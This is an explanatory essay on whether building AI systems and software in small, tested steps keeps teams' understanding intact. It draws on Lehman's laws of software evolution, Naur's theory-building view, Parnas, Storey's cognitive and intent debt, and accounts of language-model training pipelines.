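# Does incremental development by large teams preserve understanding of AI systems?

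## What understanding an AI system means, and how one is built in steps

Incremental development means building a system through a series of limited changes, testing or releasing each one before making the next. Teams have long built large software this way, and so do the laboratories that train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many people find this reassuring because they think AI systems will stay understood if large teams build them in small steps and check every step. Software researchers have measured how well teams retain this kind of understanding.

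If the claim is right, gradual progress is itself a safeguard. The people who oversee AI, inside or outside a laboratory, judge whether a model is safe and can act on that judgement. They would already understand most of each new model and would have only the latest change to study. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* takes a position close to this. It describes progress as a series of increasingly useful systems, in which the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Risk Again* (2023), expected a transition to an AI economy to last about a decade, which would leave plenty of time for the usual testing of big computer systems to catch a problem. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, compares the task to making cars and airplanes safe, "a process of iterative refinement".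 Their arguments depend on lessons from one step mostly still holding at the next, though none of them promises that developers will understand a system completely. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

If the claim is wrong, a laboratory could pass every test it set itself and still build a system that none of its staff can explain.

### Three things "understanding" can mean

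Saying that a team understands its system can mean any of three things. Predictive understanding is being able to say in advance what the system will do, including after a change. Mechanistic understanding is being able to explain which internal processes produce a behaviour. Knowledge of the design rationale is knowing why the builders made their choices, which options they rejected and what they assumed.

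A thermostat program shows how someone can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. Suppose the program switches a boiler on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21, but one odd line makes it ignore the temperature sensor for ninety seconds after the boiler starts. A caretaker who has logged the heating for three winters can say when it will come on tonight, and roughly what would happen if someone raised the lower limit to 20, without having seen the code. A newly hired programmer can read all forty lines and explain how any reading leads to the boiler switching on or off. But the programmer can't tell from the code whether the heating will run at four tomorrow morning, because that also depends on the draughts, the radiators and where the sensor is. Neither the caretaker nor the programmer knows what the odd line is for. The engineer knows, having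 asked for it because the sensor hung beside a hot pipe and read high for a minute after each start, and moving it would have cost too much. But the engineer left years ago, never read the program and doesn't know what the current version does.

Now the owner moves the sensor to another wall. The caretaker's logs all come from the old position, so the forecasts get worse. The programmer can still trace every line but can't tell whether it is safe to delete the ninety-second pause. Only the engineer can say that the reason for the pause no longer applies.

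The same split appears in frontier models, the most capable of their time. While training its 2026 models, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek ran into loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the prediction error that training is meant to reduce. Going back to an earlier saved copy helped only until the next spike. The engineers noticed that spikes went along with extreme values in the layers where the model sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, and that the choice of sub-network seemed to make the extremes worse. Two fixes worked. One made that choice using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters, and the other capped certain internal values at a fixed limit. The engineers write in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that a full theoretical account of why the fixes work "remains an open question". They could predict that the fixes would steady a training run and give their reasons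 for trying them, but they did not know the mechanism.

### The stages of a training pipeline

A training pipeline is the code, data, reward signals, settings and procedures that turn raw data into a released model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents one in unusual detail for a family of six models. The team also published the data, code and training logs, and remarks that developers who make their models downloadable rarely disclose the decisions behind them. Closed laboratories publish even less, so the details of their pipelines are partly guesswork, though the outline seems much the same.

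Developers start by selecting data. They measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Four of the six K2 models learned from the same collection of 22 trillion tokens, which includes web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. About 10 trillion of the tokens are synthetic, meaning that software, mostly other language models, produced the text. The data mix is the proportion of text from each source. The K2 team predicted how a full-scale model trained on each candidate mix would score on standard tests, and so chose a mix heavy in web text.

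Pre-training comes next and takes most of the computing power. The model starts as a large set of random numbers, called parameters or weights. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, this process repeats trillions of times. The team trained the largest K2 model on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases and changed the data mix between them. A shorter stage, called mid-training, continued the same process on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including longer documents and records of AI agents at work.

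The resulting model continues text well but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, through stages that use examples and rewards to shape its behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models". In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and each receives a reward signal, a score used to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI combines many such signals, and the weight given to each affects how the model ends up behaving. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

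Other developers arrange these parts differently. The K2 team trained five copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged their weights into one model, which took a few minutes, and fine-tuned the merged model last to fix gaps that testing it had revealed. DeepSeek fine-tuned specialist models first, applied reinforcement learning to each, and then trained one final model to match their predictions, a technique called distillation. For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek had the model in training score the answers.

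Another layer, the system prompt, requires no training. It is text that the operator places before every conversation. *DeepSeek-V4* prints one that turns on the model's highest-effort reasoning mode with the instruction "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted". Adding a sentence to the system prompt changes the model's behaviour within minutes without changing any weights.

Developers check a new model before release. OpenAI's 2025 account lists automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on trials by staff experts, and A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. After release, the model can help train later models by writing synthetic text for pre-training, supplying sample answers for fine-tuning, or serving as the teacher in a distillation. A developer may therefore need to understand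 an older model too in order to explain why a new model's data looks as it does.

Building a system this way takes many people. *DeepSeek-V4* credits 270 in research and engineering and another 48 in business and compliance. Google's report on its Gemini models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), has 3,295 authors, according to an Ars Technica count cited in Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. A list that long surely includes many who never worked on the training run, so it gives only a loose idea of how many people hold relevant knowledge. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes a much smaller post-training project, shows more clearly how the knowledge is divided. Each stage had its own leads, who drafted the account of their part, and a project manager coordinated the handover of saved models between stages. Four people made the major technical decisions together,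 and one of them, Tuo Zhao, edited the whole report and wrote the argument for the order of the stages. Such a project has shared understanding, which is knowledge of a system spread across a team without any one member needing to hold all of it.

### The pipeline and the model are different objects

Once a pipeline has run, somebody might understand its code, the weights it produced, or both. The K2 release includes 17 repositories of code, which people and AI tools wrote and a patient engineer can read. It also includes a 758-gigabyte file of weights that nobody wrote, which holds the 379 billion weights of the largest model.

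Developers can look up every one of these numbers and record the model's internal activity on any prompt. Quanta Magazine explains that this information doesn't amount to an explanation, and that developers can't use it to tell how the model will respond to a new prompt. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott identifies what is missing. Engineers know what they train the model to do, the training procedure, and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. They have no thorough account of which other abilities will appear during training or how the weights produce them. The size of the staff matters little to this gap. Trott supposes that OpenAI's employees collectively know the training details and weights of ChatGPT, "even if that cumulative knowledge is distributed across multiple individuals". Pooling that knowledge would give a complete picture of the pipeline, but it would not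 supply the missing account of the model's abilities.

The three kinds of understanding therefore come to different things for the two objects.

| | Training pipeline | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive understanding | Saying what a change in code, data or rewards will do to a training run | Saying how the model will respond to a prompt that nobody has tried |
| Mechanistic understanding | Reading the code and following the data through it | Tracing an answer to the weights and internal activity that produced it |
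| Design rationale | Knowing why the team chose this data mix or that reward signal | Does not exist for a single weight, since nobody chose it; the reasons all belong to the pipeline |

Knowing the pipeline helps a team predict some things about the model. The four K2 models that shared a data collection differ almost tenfold in size, but their prediction errors followed nearly identical curves once the team put them on a common scale. A team that sees such regularity can forecast the average error of its next model quite well. But average error is a coarse measure, and the team can infer almost nothing from it about how the model will respond to a user who asks for medical advice.

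This affects how far research on ordinary software applies. Studies of how quickly programmers forget code, or of what a project loses when they resign, apply directly to the pipeline because it is software that people maintain. But nobody ever knew why a weight in the trained model has its value, so nobody can forget it. Applying the studies to the model therefore requires a further argument. One could argue that people who lose track of the pipeline also lose whatever ability they had to predict what the model will do, or that a team's hard-won knowledge of how a model behaves fades as knowledge of code does. Both arguments sound plausible, but a study of programmers and their code does not establish either.

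### What counts as a step

An increment in AI development may be a change to the code, such as the new formula DeepSeek's latest models use to score their sub-networks before sending text to them. It may also be a new data mix, like the one the K2 team introduced halfway through pre-training, or a new reward signal, like the one OpenAI added in April 2025 that drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Or it may be a release, which bundles many such changes into the version users get.

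The small updates to the weights during training do not count as steps, because no person looks at one before the next is made. The closest thing to an inspection point within a training run is a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model at that moment. The K2 team published 68 checkpoints for its largest model.

How large a step looks depends on what one measures and which versions one compares. DeepSeek's largest 2026 model keeps much of the design of earlier ones, and its post-training largely repeats the previous version's, with one major substitution. But between the two pre-trained models, the number of weights rose from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion, and the score on a test of factual recall rose from 28.3 to 55.2. Developers inside the company presumably saw this happen through hundreds of modest changes, while an outside overseer who had studied the previous release saw a single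 large change.

The steps also don't always come one after another. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in the year before May 2025. It says that for such an update, staff often test many minor adjustments independently, combine them into a single model, and evaluate that model for launch. The K2 team likewise trained its five specialists separately before merging them. In both cases the developers tried out the parts separately, but the combined model that went to users was new, and what anyone knew about it came from the last round of tests.

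## The case that small steps keep a system understood

People who trust gradual development seldom explain why it should preserve understanding, but the argument works much like a proof by induction. If a team understands the current version of its system and makes one change small enough for everyone involved to understand fully, then the team also understands the next version. The same reasoning applies to every later version, however large the system becomes.

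Ordinary working habits support this case. Teams test after each change, so a fault tends to show soon after it is introduced. If the tests passed on Monday and failed on Tuesday, with only three changes in between, one of those changes is probably the cause, and whoever made it still remembers what it was for. Colleagues also commonly review a change before it goes in, so several people have at least seen each part of the code. Done well, these habits would preserve all three kinds of understanding, because the team sees how behaviour shifts with each change, reads the change itself and hears the reason for it while the reason is fresh.

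The induction holds only if people retain what they knew about earlier versions and each change is small enough for them to absorb. Software researchers have studied the size of changes since the 1970s, and one proposed a law about it.

### Lehman's law of familiarity

Between 1974 and 1996, the computer scientist Meir Lehman formulated eight "laws of software evolution" for programs that must keep changing along with the real-world activities they serve. The fifth, the law of conservation of familiarity, holds that a system's average growth per release stays the same over its life. According to *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997), a system evolves satisfactorily only while the people involved with it, including developers, sales staff and users, maintain a thorough understanding of what it contains and how it behaves. Too much growth weakens that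 understanding.

Command of contents and behaviour takes in mechanistic and predictive understanding. The law is silent on design rationale.

Lehman explains in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* that everyone working on a release has to learn what it requires of them. The more the release changes, the more they have to learn, and the speed at which they learn limits how fast and how well the work goes. The data suggested one or more critical release sizes, beyond which a project starts to behave differently, so Lehman did not think the difficulty rises in proportion to size.

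*The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) documents how the law kept changing. In 1978, Lehman warned that each system develops a typical "increment of safe growth", and that a project that exceeds it will run into quality problems, delays and extra costs. By 1980 he had dropped the safe limit and claimed only that the amount of change per release stays statistically constant. In that version, people lose some of their familiarity with the system at each release and need time to regain it before the next one. The 1996 wording brought back something like a limit, in which the need to stay familiar with the system constrains its growth.

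These claims differ in what would refute them. A project that grows in wild bursts refutes the 1980 version, but it supports the 1978 version if each burst ends in trouble.

### What happened to OS/360

The evidence for the law came mainly from OS/360, the operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, analysed 21 releases and measured size in modules, the separate units of code that made up the system. OS/360 grew by an average of about 200 modules per release. The increments varied a lot, but nearly all were below about 400 modules.

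Three releases went over the 400 level. One was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two brought long delays and disappointing performance, and with one of them, release 20, the operating system split into at least two independent systems, which nobody had planned. Releases near or above the 400 level also tended to be followed by one or more releases with much less growth.

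The level hardly changed in almost a decade, although IBM's programmers gained experience, wrote more in high-level languages and got better tools. Belady and Lehman concluded that the level was a property of the system and the organisation together. If they were right, a team can't count on better tools to let it take bigger steps safely.

This suggests that bounded steps keep a system manageable, but the evidence is thin. Three exceptions among 21 releases can't establish a threshold, and Belady and Lehman said that their model described the process without explaining it. They inferred the role of familiarity from module counts and experience of such projects, without measuring what anyone understood. An overstretched test department might have produced much the same pattern.

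However, in the same data, Belady and Lehman also recorded the fraction of the system's modules that programmers had to handle for each release. On the curve they fitted, this fraction rises from about 14 percent at the start to roughly two thirds by the twenty-first release. The average net addition stayed about the same, but programmers had to handle a growing share of the system to make it. The intervals between releases also lengthened, because programmers handled about eleven modules a day for most of the system's life.

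When the programmers worked faster, they handled a larger share of the system in the same release. Belady and Lehman took this as a sign that people under pressure were removing the symptoms of faults and leaving the causes in place, and some people involved in the process confirmed it. This is worrying for anyone who relies on step-by-step testing, because a team that removes a symptom will see its test pass but will have learned very little about its system.

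### The argument for early release

Belady and Lehman nonetheless favoured releasing early, and their argument is still one of the best for small steps. Users always do things with a program that its developers didn't anticipate, so every release reveals new faults. Releasing early limits how many of these faults build up together. If a team keeps adding changes without exposing them to real use, the faults start to depend on one another and become far harder to untangle, and some can't be detected until somebody has repaired another fault that was hiding them.

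But they required that the code be stable before release and that each release establish a fixed reference version of the code and its documentation.

Belady and Lehman also warned against expecting too much from tests. A test can reveal that a program departs from what somebody expected, but it can't show that no faults remain. How much it reveals depends on the money and time available, and on how well the test designers understand the whole program, the changes and the intended behaviour. On their account, people who no longer understand the program will write worse tests. This weakens a common argument for incremental development, that tests keep the system understood, because the tests also depend on that understanding.

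A small model in the same paper shows how a system can get harder to understand without getting buggier. Suppose that in each round of work a team removes exactly as many faults as it creates. The total never changes, so a count of open bugs would not reveal the growing difficulty. But some faults date from the original design, others were introduced while repairing those, and others while repairing the repairs, and the number of possible histories doubles with every round. Belady and Lehman held that a team can't maintain a system effectively without telling leftover faults from new ones, and that complete understanding therefore takes "a knowledge of the history as well as of the state" of the system.

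### How the law fared in later tests

Lehman came to doubt parts of the law. In 1997 he and his colleagues examined a financial transaction system from Logica that had grown by about 86 modules per release over 21 releases. The peaks and troughs in its growth looked strikingly like those of OS/360. But the researchers put a question mark against the law because they were no longer sure that average growth stays constant. They thought rising complexity might reduce it and better technology might increase it.

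Open-source software, whose code and history anyone can inspect, then made much larger tests possible. Herraiz and colleagues tabulate nine of them. By their count, the law of familiarity failed in four, held in two and held partly in one, while the remaining two entries give no verdict on it. The failures mostly came from projects whose growth was speeding up. Linux, the best-known case, grew at an accelerating pace for years and settled into steady growth only after version 2.5. The law still partly applied to Linux, because little changed from one minor release to the next and people could stay familiar with the system, but each major release broke that continuity.

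Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (*Towards a Better Understanding of Software Evolution*, 2013) tested three readings of the law on nine open-source programs: that the net number of modules added per release is constant, that the percentage of new functions declines, and that the total number of changes declines. None of the three held for any of the programs. One of the programs, the file-sharing software Samba, grew from about 5,500 lines of code to more than a million in fifteen years, according to an earlier paper of the same title (Xie, Chen and Neamtiu, 2009).

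The result is less decisive than it sounds because the test for constant growth was harsh. Neamtiu and colleagues compared the actual increments with a hypothetical series in which every release grew by exactly the average amount. Lehman's claim was about the average over many releases, and OS/360 itself, whose growth varied from release to release, would probably have failed the test. Neamtiu and colleagues also found that releases with many changes tend to precede smaller ones, the pattern Belady and Lehman had described. They said the laws they could not confirm might need sharper definitions or might not apply to open-source development.

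In *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013) ran into the problem of defining "constrained" growth. They studied two decades of glibc, a library of basic functions that most Linux-based systems rely on. It grew steadily by about 1,400 lines a month until 1994, then by about 7,500 a month until 2005, and then stopped growing. Some researchers treat steady growth as unconstrained, while others apply that term only to accelerating growth, so the same record either breaks the law or obeys it, depending on the definition. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025), a study of 95 projects, puts off discussing the law, partly because it is worded so vaguely.

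The glibc study also points to team size as an explanation, separate from familiarity. For most of the period no more than six people were committing code, which limited how much could be written. Linux could speed up because it kept adding developers. According to Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues, Linux avoided the limit that familiarity would otherwise impose by organising developers in a hierarchy and dividing the code into modules. Somebody working on one module can then ignore most of what happens in the others.

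The 1980 version of the law, that growth per release stays constant, therefore looks false as a general rule. There is less evidence against the 1978 warning, mostly because hardly anyone has tested it. Linux provides some evidence against it, since Herraiz and colleagues report that a standard index of code maintainability rose over time. But that index is calculated from the code. To learn whether people were keeping up, researchers would have had to ask the developers of a fast-growing project what they still knew about it, and in these studies they didn't.

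Linux is probably better evidence for the reassuring view than the law is. It suggests that a system can grow very fast and stay workable if its builders divide it well enough to understand it collectively, even though no one understands all of it. A laboratory can organise its training pipeline this way, but not the weights the pipeline produces, because nobody designed the boundaries between their parts.

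### The same reasoning applied to AI

Several prominent writers on AI expect iteration to help AI development as it helped the development of older technologies, though they don't all expect the same benefits from it.

In a longer version of his comparison with cars and airplanes, posted on X in 2024, LeCun argued that nobody in 1925 could have worked out how to make long-haul passenger jets safe, because nobody had yet invented the turbojet. Jets later became extremely safe through decades of careful engineering rather than a special recipe for safety. In his view, engineers can't make a machine safe before they know roughly what it is, and once they know, they make it safe by refining it. He does not extend this confidence to the current kind of language model, which he has argued is not controllable. He prefers systems that plan towards explicit objectives within built-in guardrails.

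K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made a more detailed case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating text or designing a circuit, rather than as the single self-rewriting agent that many discussions imagine. Services can increasingly take over the work of developing new services. Progress then looks like ordinary research and development, in which people specify a product, build it, test it and improve it. Drexler accepts that the algorithms inside a service may be opaque, but developers can still know what the service is for, what data it learned from and what resources it has. He thinks this gives them a good deal of control. In the terms used here, his case relies on knowledge of each service's purpose and limits rather than on mechanistic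 understanding.

The essayist Brian Tomasik, who writes about how future technology might cause suffering, comes closest to claiming that small steps keep a system understood. He expects that people who develop a system over a long period will know well how it performs, so its behaviour is less likely to surprise them completely. This is predictive understanding, which people gain by working with the system over time, as the caretaker did with the heating.

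The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly even when it improves fast. Slow adoption also filters out unreliable systems, because an organisation will not give important decisions to a system that hasn't proved reliable on less important ones. In one of their examples, a system that takes instructions absurdly literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with something dangerous.

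OpenAI applies the idea to its own products under the name iterative deployment. In 2019 the company at first held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 out of caution. The company says in its 2025 account of safety and alignment that it was then preparing for a sudden jump to very powerful AI, a view it has since dropped. Each release is now meant to give society time to adapt, as well as to teach the company about safety and misuse. This is close to Belady and Lehman's argument for early release, including the idea that real users reveal what a test department can't.

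### Reliable is not the same as understood

Most of these arguments, if they succeed, show that iteration makes systems reliable, which doesn't require that anyone can explain the systems. The jets in LeCun's argument are safe, the services in Drexler's do their jobs, and the organisations in Narayanan and Kapoor's adopt what has worked.

Suppose a shop's payment program sometimes fails because a bank's server doesn't respond. A programmer makes it try again after two seconds, and the failures nearly stop. The program is now more reliable, but the programmer has learned nothing about why the server doesn't respond. If the cause gets worse, the retries will hide it for a while. A hundred such fixes, each a small, tested step, could give the shop a dependable program full of behaviour that nobody can explain. The OS/360 programmers who removed symptoms under pressure did much the same thing.

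Reliability brings some understanding. A team that has watched a system handle a million ordinary cases can predict the next ordinary case very well, but its predictions are less dependable when conditions change. Narayanan and Kapoor's filter catches faults that appear in low-stakes use, and may well catch most of them, but it is less effective against faults that appear only when the stakes or the system's powers are higher. Belady and Lehman saw a mild form of this problem with every release of OS/360, because users' conditions always differed from those in the test department.

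Tomasik distinguishes being familiar with a system's performance from being able to explain it, and he expects the root causes of failures to become harder to find as systems grow more complex. A team can get better at predicting what its system will do in familiar conditions while getting worse at explaining why, and to outsiders it would still seem fully in control of its work.

Aviation is the usual example, but Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on safety at OpenAI, describes two weaknesses of the comparison in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025). Commercial flying took decades to become as safe as it is, and AI is moving too fast to allow that long. Success is also easier to recognise in aviation, where a flight has gone well if the passengers arrive unharmed, on time and with their luggage. Nobody has an equally clear definition of success for an AI system that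 answers questions on any subject and carries out tasks on its own.

Barak raises these points about safety, but they apply at least as strongly to understanding. People learn from iteration when they can compare what happened with what should have happened and have time to explain the difference before the next version arrives. They will miss some differences if success is vaguely defined, and will explain fewer of the ones they notice if time is short.

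Similarly, in every version of Lehman's law that mentions familiarity, people keep their command of a system only while each step adds no more than they can learn. Taking many steps is therefore not enough if the steps are too large. On OS/360 the limit seemed to be about 400 modules, and IBM took longer over each release as the system grew.

The equivalent for a frontier model is unclear. The number of weights is a poor candidate, since nobody reads weights. New abilities, or changes to the data and reward signals, might be better candidates, but a change that looks minor in the pipeline can affect the model in unexpected ways. Even the ordinary code around a model may now be growing too fast for people to understand. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents for software engineering, developers reported that coding agents produced code faster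 than they could understand it. LeCun, Drexler, Narayanan and Kapoor all either recommend incremental development or expect it, but none of them says how large a step people can understand before the next one.

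## The case that understanding erodes as a system grows

People may lose track of a system as a whole even if they can follow every step. In the 1980s, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a programmer can know exactly what a change does without knowing whether it fits the program's plan. This is a reason to doubt the case for small steps, which assumes that a team that understands its system and one small change to it also understands the result.

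### The theory in the programmers' heads

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build in their minds, and that code and documents are secondary. His main example was a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run.

A team that Naur calls group A had written a compiler that worked very well. A second team, group B, needed a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. By contract, group A supplied its full annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

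Group B worked out how to add the new features and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, group B did not use facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. It instead designed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the original structure. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that worked within the structure, which helped group B get the compiler it wanted.

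Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without any guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that additions of many different kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

Group B was highly motivated and had the relevant documents, but in Naur's view it lacked a theory of the program, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of something can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Students who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration must also recognise that the law applies to both pendulums and planets before they have Newton's theory. Naur thought people can't write down rules for this kind of recognition, just as they can't list the criteria by which they recognise a face or a tune. Programmers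 rely on it when they see that a new demand resembles something their program already does.

A programmer with the theory can say which part of the world each piece of the program deals with, why it is the way it is, and how best to add something new. The theory therefore includes the design rationale, and adding something new also draws on predictive and mechanistic understanding.

Naur described a program as alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes, and as dead once that team dissolves. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, so its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive only if they work closely with people who already have the theory, much as music students learn an instrument by playing it under supervision.

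Naur called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from documents alone, but he also said that reviving it is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. The milder claim is easier to believe, since a new team can surely form some theory of an old program, though it may not be the one the code was written to fit. He generally preferred to let the new team discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

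The compiler story supports the milder claim. It is a single case, and Naur had no comparison group with better documents or more time. He also described a monitoring system for factories, about 200,000 lines long in each installation. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time for years and couldn't think of any more documentation that would help them. Programmers at the sites that used it had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the fault-finders cleared up easily. In both stories competent people had access to the written material, so poor record-keeping isn't an obvious explanation for the difficulties.

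### How correct changes can ruin a plan

Programmers can usually make a given change in many ways, which Naur described as "all correct" if one looks only at the code and the resulting behaviour. Some extend the program's theory naturally, while others are patches unrelated to it. Both kinds pass tests of behaviour, and only somebody who has the theory can tell them apart.

A ferry company's booking program might store every fare without tax and have a single routine add 20 percent tax when a customer pays. The designer did this so that a new tax rate would mean changing one number. Then the manager wants receipts to show the full price, so a programmer has the receipt code multiply the fare by 1.2. A colleague does the same for refunds. Later the government exempts islanders from the tax, and another programmer divides their fares by 1.2 in advance so that the tax routine brings them back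 to the right amount.

Each change takes a line or two and does what the manager wanted. A reviewer who doesn't know the plan has no reason to object. Two years later the tax rises to 22 percent, and the designer, who never left the company, changes the one number. The program now prints wrong receipts, refunds too little and charges islanders £50.83 for a £50 ticket.

In *Software Aging* (1994), the software engineer David Parnas wrote that the designer of a program usually has a simple concept in mind, and anyone who knows the concept can find the places that a change must touch. People who don't know it make changes that break it, which Parnas called "ignorant surgery". Understanding the program then requires knowing both the original rules and the exceptions. After many such changes, nobody understands the program, because the original designers no longer do and the people who made the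 changes never did.

Parnas argues that a program can become incomprehensible even while everyone who works on it is still employed. For a laboratory that keeps its staff, this is more worrying than Naur's argument that a program dies when its team dissolves. A training pipeline could collect exceptions as Parnas's programs do, for instance through data filters that each fix one bad behaviour and that nobody later dares to remove.

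Making the steps smaller doesn't prevent any of this, since the changes to the ferry program were about as small as changes get. Smaller steps might even make the damage harder to notice, because a reviewer who sees two changed lines will tend to check only whether they work. Small steps do help if somebody compares each one with the design. Parnas wanted reviewers to do this and to have the power to veto changes that save time now but do great harm later. However, this protection depends on the reviewers' knowledge of the design, which is itself at risk as the system grows.

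### Whether writing things down would help

Parnas had more faith in software documentation than Naur did, though he thought most of it was incomplete and imprecise, and that maintainers ignored it for good reason. He recommended that programmers write precise documentation in mathematical notation as they designed the program.

Parnas also reported a small experiment that bears on Naur's claim about revival. He asked an undergraduate to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The student had to examine every routine carefully, suggested some changes, and ended up with a working, well-documented program. This counts against the idea that a program dies for good when its team breaks up. But Parnas didn't say how large the program was, or whether the student recovered the author's plan or worked out a new one. The student also learned by working through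 the code, which is closer to Naur's picture of learning than reading someone else's documents would have been.

Even so, Parnas thought that software inevitably ages. Designers can prepare a program for the changes they foresee, but over the years people will make changes that violate the original assumptions.

Martin Monperrus (2026) argues in *Knowledge as Code* that code can hold knowledge outside any one person's mind, in a form that can be checked by running it. One of his examples is a simplified program that calculates radiation doses for cancer treatment. It contains a number measured on one particular machine, with a note of when it was measured. A test repeats the measurement and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2 percent or more. This knowledge can outlast whoever wrote it. But the code doesn't include the reason for choosing 2 percent rather than 5, which a programmer would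 need to know before loosening the limit. Somebody could add the reason in a comment, but as with other documentation, there is a risk that nobody will write it.

### Storey's three debts

Programmers have long used "technical debt" to mean shortcuts in code that save time now but make later changes harder. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) adds cognitive debt and intent debt, partly because of an experience in an entrepreneurship course she taught.

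Student teams in the course spent a semester building software products, quickly adding features. By week eight, one team had stalled because simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed technical debt, meaning messy code and hurried shortcuts. When Storey went through the problem with them, none of them could explain how the parts of the system were supposed to work together or why they had made certain design decisions, and they hadn't written the reasons down.

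If Storey's diagnosis is right, a team can lose the theory of its program within two months, and she doesn't mention anyone leaving. But this is a teacher's diagnosis of one team. She grants that the code may also have been messy, so it's hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the code and how much from the students' poor understanding of it. She doesn't say what the other teams did differently.

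Her model distinguishes the debts by where they reside.

| | What is wrong | Where it resides | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical debt | Shortcuts and poor structure make the system hard to change | Code | Messy code, which developers can see and tools can measure |
| Cognitive debt | The team understands less of the system than its work requires | People | Reluctance to change things; changes with surprising results; newcomers who stay lost despite the documentation; colleagues who no longer know who knows what; only one or two people who truly understand the system |
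| Intent debt | Goals, constraints and reasons are missing from the records or out of date | Documents, tests and other records | Behaviour that drifts from what people believe the system should do; AI agents whose changes work but miss the point; constraints, such as privacy rules, that people gradually forget |

Each debt can add to the others. If nobody recorded what a system is for, newcomers can't form an accurate picture of it, so they can't write down its purpose for the next newcomer. They also make worse decisions about the code, which make it harder to reason about.

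The best time for a team to record its reasons for a decision is when it makes the decision. Recovering them afterwards is difficult and sometimes impossible, whereas the team can still clean up messy code years later.

Some readers of Storey's blog objected that this describes poor engineering, and that clear specifications, rigorous reviews and thorough testing would prevent it. Storey agrees in principle, but she thinks even disciplined teams will have to hold back deliberately, because AI has made code so easy to produce that a system can change faster than people can understand it.

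The evidence for the model is mostly testimony. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, including Storey, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, most of them articles by people who work in software. These writers describe code that works and passes its tests but that nobody can explain, a problem that stays hidden until somebody has to change or repair the system. One of them says that a fault that would take ten minutes to fix if someone understood the system takes four hours to investigate when no one does.

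Some writers suggest tracking how long a team takes to recover from failures and how many of its changes go wrong. Another proposes picking the files that change most often and checking whether two engineers can explain each one. The second approach tests understanding more directly, since failures can rise for many reasons and might not rise until understanding has already been lost.

Tavantzis and colleagues say that these are patterns in people's accounts and don't show how common the problem is. Many of the accounts respond to a post by Storey that popularised the term, so they provide little independent confirmation. Whether missing reasons cause missing understanding is still untested, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes empirical studies of missing comprehension in general as rare.

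### Did anyone ever understand the whole system?

The main objection to the erosion view is that teams building large systems never had a complete understanding to lose. Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, interviewed people from 17 large projects. They found that knowledge of the field a system was meant to serve was spread thinly among the staff, and that communication often broke down. Storey cites the study to support the point that no single developer understands all of a large system. Such projects still delivered software, so a team evidently doesn't need complete understanding.

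Storey accepts this and asks only for sufficient shared understanding, which is enough knowledge across the team to change the system safely and coordinate the work. A programmer can know nothing about the payment code, for example, as long as a colleague understands it and the programmer knows whom to ask. Tavantzis and colleagues accordingly define cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its current or future work requires.

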